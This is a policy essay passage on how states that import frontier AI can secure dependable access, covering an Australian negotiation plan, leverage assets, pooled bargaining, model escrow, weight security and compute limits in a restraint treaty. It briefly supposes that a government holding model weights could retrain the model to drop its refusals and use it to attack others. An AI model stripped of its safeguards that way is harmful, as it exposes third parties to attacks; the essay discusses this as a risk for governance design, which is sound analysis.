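A provider has the most reason to keep its promises if it also needs something from the receiving state. Merchant offers the most detailed plan for such an arrangement. Australia would negotiate with the US government, AI companies and data center operators for parity with American capability and a reliable American supply of computing power in Australia for sensitive work.

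The agreement with the US government would name access to frontier AI as a priority and exempt Australia from export controls on AI models. Merchant insists that it be separate from other negotiations. A similar deal with Britain depended on progress in unrelated trade talks, which allowed the United States to suspend it as a punishment.

AI companies would agree to provide the Australian government with their newest models on its classified systems, without unreasonable restrictions on use. Australian businesses would get the same models as American customers, at capped prices. Existing agreements cover much less. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic covers safety research, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. Britain's agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit the companies to deploying AI in government but don't cover terms for the wider market.

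Data center operators want land, planning approval and connections to the electricity grid, all of which Australian governments control. In return, Merchant would ask the operators to guarantee capacity, continuity and prices for sensitive work.

Merchant expects these public commitments to make withdrawal politically embarrassing, but thinks they will last only as long as American interests support them. Australia therefore needs assets that give it leverage. Such an asset has to be critical, meaning other parts of the AI supply chain can't function without it; hard to replace, meaning the United States can't redesign the chain to avoid it; and scarce, meaning Australia is the only or main source. The Dutch company ASML meets all three conditions because nobody else makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

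According to Merchant, none of Australia's assets gives it enough leverage yet. Processed gallium, a metal used to make semiconductors, comes closest to showing how investment could change that. China produces about 98% of the world's gallium. Projects already planned would give Australia about 32% of the processed supply from outside China by 2028–29, and a second refinery would raise its share to 55%. Merchant also suggests hosting data centers where American companies train frontier models, since a company that has installed billions of dollars' worth of chips can't easily leave. The third option is specialized security testing of models.

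Merchant adds a fourth condition for a country that is not a close ally, which is that it must be able to credibly threaten to withhold the asset. Merchant thinks Australia should instead make itself indispensable, and that such a threat would be self-defeating, since the United States values Australia's assets partly because they come from a trusted partner.

This fits the Trump administration's approach, which Axios describes as judging allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race. But an ally's value by that measure can fall. If American companies found another source of gallium, Australia would have less protection even though it had kept every promise.

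### The critics' reply

In June 2026, two months before Merchant's plan appeared, The Strategist published a forceful argument against relying on negotiated access. It was responding to a proposal similar to Merchant's by the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian think tank. The article argues that a capability a state has to bargain for is not sovereign, because another state can withdraw it. It cites the International Criminal Court, which reportedly lost access to technology services in 2025 after the United States sanctioned a prosecutor. Such systems tend to fail all at once, leaving little time to negotiate.

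The June controls support this criticism. Ties to the American economy may have shortened the outage, but they didn't prevent it, even for American businesses.

The critics and Merchant agree on more than their language suggests. The Strategist accepts interdependence for many purposes but wants domestic control of the most critical systems. Merchant mainly wants access to the best models, which Australian control can't provide. A state could do both by using a model it holds itself for its most sensitive systems and negotiating access to frontier models for the rest.

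### States with little to offer

Many receiving states have no source of leverage comparable to gallium or ASML. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, based partly on an expert workshop in June 2026, considers trading assured frontier access for safety commitments. It finds this most workable for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and unclear for the rest. Even a country with leverage may be able to use it only once before the provider finds another supplier.

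Small states can bargain together. IPPR's *Locked in* concludes that even Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone, and that it should pool its strengths with other middle powers. A group is also harder to cut off quietly than a single small country. But a provider can divide the group by offering a few members better terms.

A small state may also do better by asking for things the provider can easily share. Sharing early test results, finished fixes and attack warnings takes almost no extra computing power and helps stop attacks that could spread to the provider's own country. Chatham House suggests reserving money and negotiating with alternative suppliers in advance, which a state can do without leverage over its original provider.

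The provider's commercial ambitions also help make shared defenses dependable. Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) urges the United States to become the world's default AI supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. The desire to win customers gives even a small customer some influence over the provider, as long as it can still buy from another supplier.

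### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Lag | Withdrawal | Choice of threats | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum delay | Helps directly | No help | No help | The provider sends a weaker version |
| Model on national soil | Helps only with regular updates | Protects for some months | Lets the state choose | Updates stop, or the copy needs permission to run |
| Escrowed weights | No help | Protects after release | Helps only after release | Deposits stop, or trustees act too late |
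| Notice and export exemptions | Avoids some licensing delays | Helps until an emergency | No help | A new government changes the rules |
| Several providers | Helps if one is faster | Helps if they are independent | A second model may find omissions | One government controls them all |
| Joint assessment and requests | No help | No help | Helps directly | The provider refuses or does poor work |
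| Mutual dependence | Gives leverage for faster delivery | Makes it costlier | Gives leverage for requests | The provider finds a substitute |

Together, a deadline, a local copy and a right to request work cover all three problems if the provider keeps updating the copy. This combination also requires the provider to accept the most risk.

### What a provider has to fear

A model's weights are in effect a single computer file. *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that whoever has that file is in nearly the same position as the company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. It also cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that even large investments in security might not stop the most capable states from stealing the weights. Keeping copies abroad adds places where they could be stolen.

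A theft would also hurt the receiving state. An attacker who would otherwise have needed six months to catch up would have the capability immediately, and everyone would be exposed for longer.

Model weights are hard to protect properly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would confine them to isolated networks, each inside a single building and running only approved software, with no direct network connection between sites. Large transfers out would require encrypted physical media. Australia or Britain could probably run such a site, but many smaller states could not. A provider might reasonably refuse them a local copy even if it trusted their intentions.

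The provider also has to consider that once it can no longer monitor the weights, even a friendly government could retrain the model to drop its refusals and use it to attack others. The provider could limit this danger by placing only its previous-generation model abroad. That model would be a decent fallback for routine defense, though a difference of one generation decided the result of Britain's Zero Energy test.

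Even a sincere promise may not survive a serious threat to the provider's own security. Patell and Guest explain why in their work on American promises to adversaries, and much of their reasoning also applies to allies. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a government that AI has made far richer and more powerful. Intentions can also change when new leaders take office or existing ones change their minds. An ally has somewhat better protection than an adversary because the provider will want the ally's cooperation on other matters for years to come.

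Patell and Guest distinguish between measures that discourage breaking a promise and measures that make it nearly impossible. Deadlines, notice periods and exemptions only discourage it. A local copy that runs without the provider's permission makes it almost impossible to withdraw that version. Providers would be reluctant to supply such a copy for that reason, so the most dependable terms are likely to be the hardest to get.

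A provider will almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies. The receiving state could accept one that expires after two weeks unless the provider renews it and explains why in confidence. The exception could also cover only the newest models, as the June order did, though no agreement with foreign governments required it to.

### A fallback within a promise of restraint

These terms would be useful to any importer of AI. But a state that has promised not to build frontier AI also needs a fallback in case the provider withdraws, and a large enough fallback could look like the program it gave up.

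A treaty could permit AI systems trained with less than a set amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 operations. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

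Even a modest fallback has enough hardware to break that limit of 10^24 operations. Running 50 copies of the open model Kimi K3, at 64 chips each, would require 3,200 chips. If those chips were like the H100 and the state used them all for training, they would reach the limit in half a week. The 64 chips needed for a single copy would reach it in about six months. To enforce such a strict limit, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them.

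The milder bargain, in which the leader keeps developing, allows a higher limit. The American rules of January 2025 controlled closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 3,200 chips would need almost a year to perform that many operations, and the state would have no fallback during that year.

The conflict returns if the fallback has to replace the provider for the whole economy. With invented but plausible numbers, 2,000 copies of the model would need 128,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days. A state can therefore reassure its provider most easily by limiting the fallback to critical systems and leaving ordinary businesses to find their own fallbacks.

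The two sides would also have to decide whether the limit changes over time. Training methods keep improving, so a fixed limit would allow better models every year, which would suit the receiving state. A provider might prefer a limit of, say, a tenth of its own largest training run, but then it would have to disclose the size of that run.

Inference-only capacity could ease suspicion further. A state could buy inference chips, or keep its clusters small and the links between them too slow for efficient joint training, though training across distant data centers is becoming easier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers hardware that needs authorization to operate in clusters above a set size. This would be a stronger safeguard, but a provider that controlled the authorization could switch off the fallback as well as the main service.

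A pooled fallback would be even harder. If twenty states pooled 3,200 chips each, they would have 64,000, and a provider would have trouble telling this shared backup from the early stages of a joint frontier program like the one Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose.

A right to resume development would give the state a formal way to leave the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a fixed-term AI agreement with a similar exit. After the term ends, a new organization would set the conditions under which development could safely continue.

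An agreement on shared defenses could count an unjustified cutoff as such an event and respond in stages. Trustees might release escrowed weights after a week, and the training limit might rise tenfold after three months. Responding in stages would give the provider time to correct a mistake before the agreement collapsed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also calls for graduated responses within an international system of conditional access to AI.

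However, the right to resume does little for a state that can't use it. A data center takes about two years to build, and frontier AI would keep advancing in the meantime. To make its threat credible, a state would have to keep engineers, electricity and a site ready, which would make the provider more suspicious. In Stafford and Trager's model, both sides keep the pact because the laggard can resume racing, which suggests that the provider should tolerate some of this preparation.

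For most states, a right to change suppliers would be more useful. If the provider cut off access without good reason, the state could buy from a rival or join another group's program without breaking its promise. It could switch within weeks if it had already tested the rival's model. The provider may also worry more about losing a customer to its main competitor than about the distant prospect of a small country building its own frontier AI.
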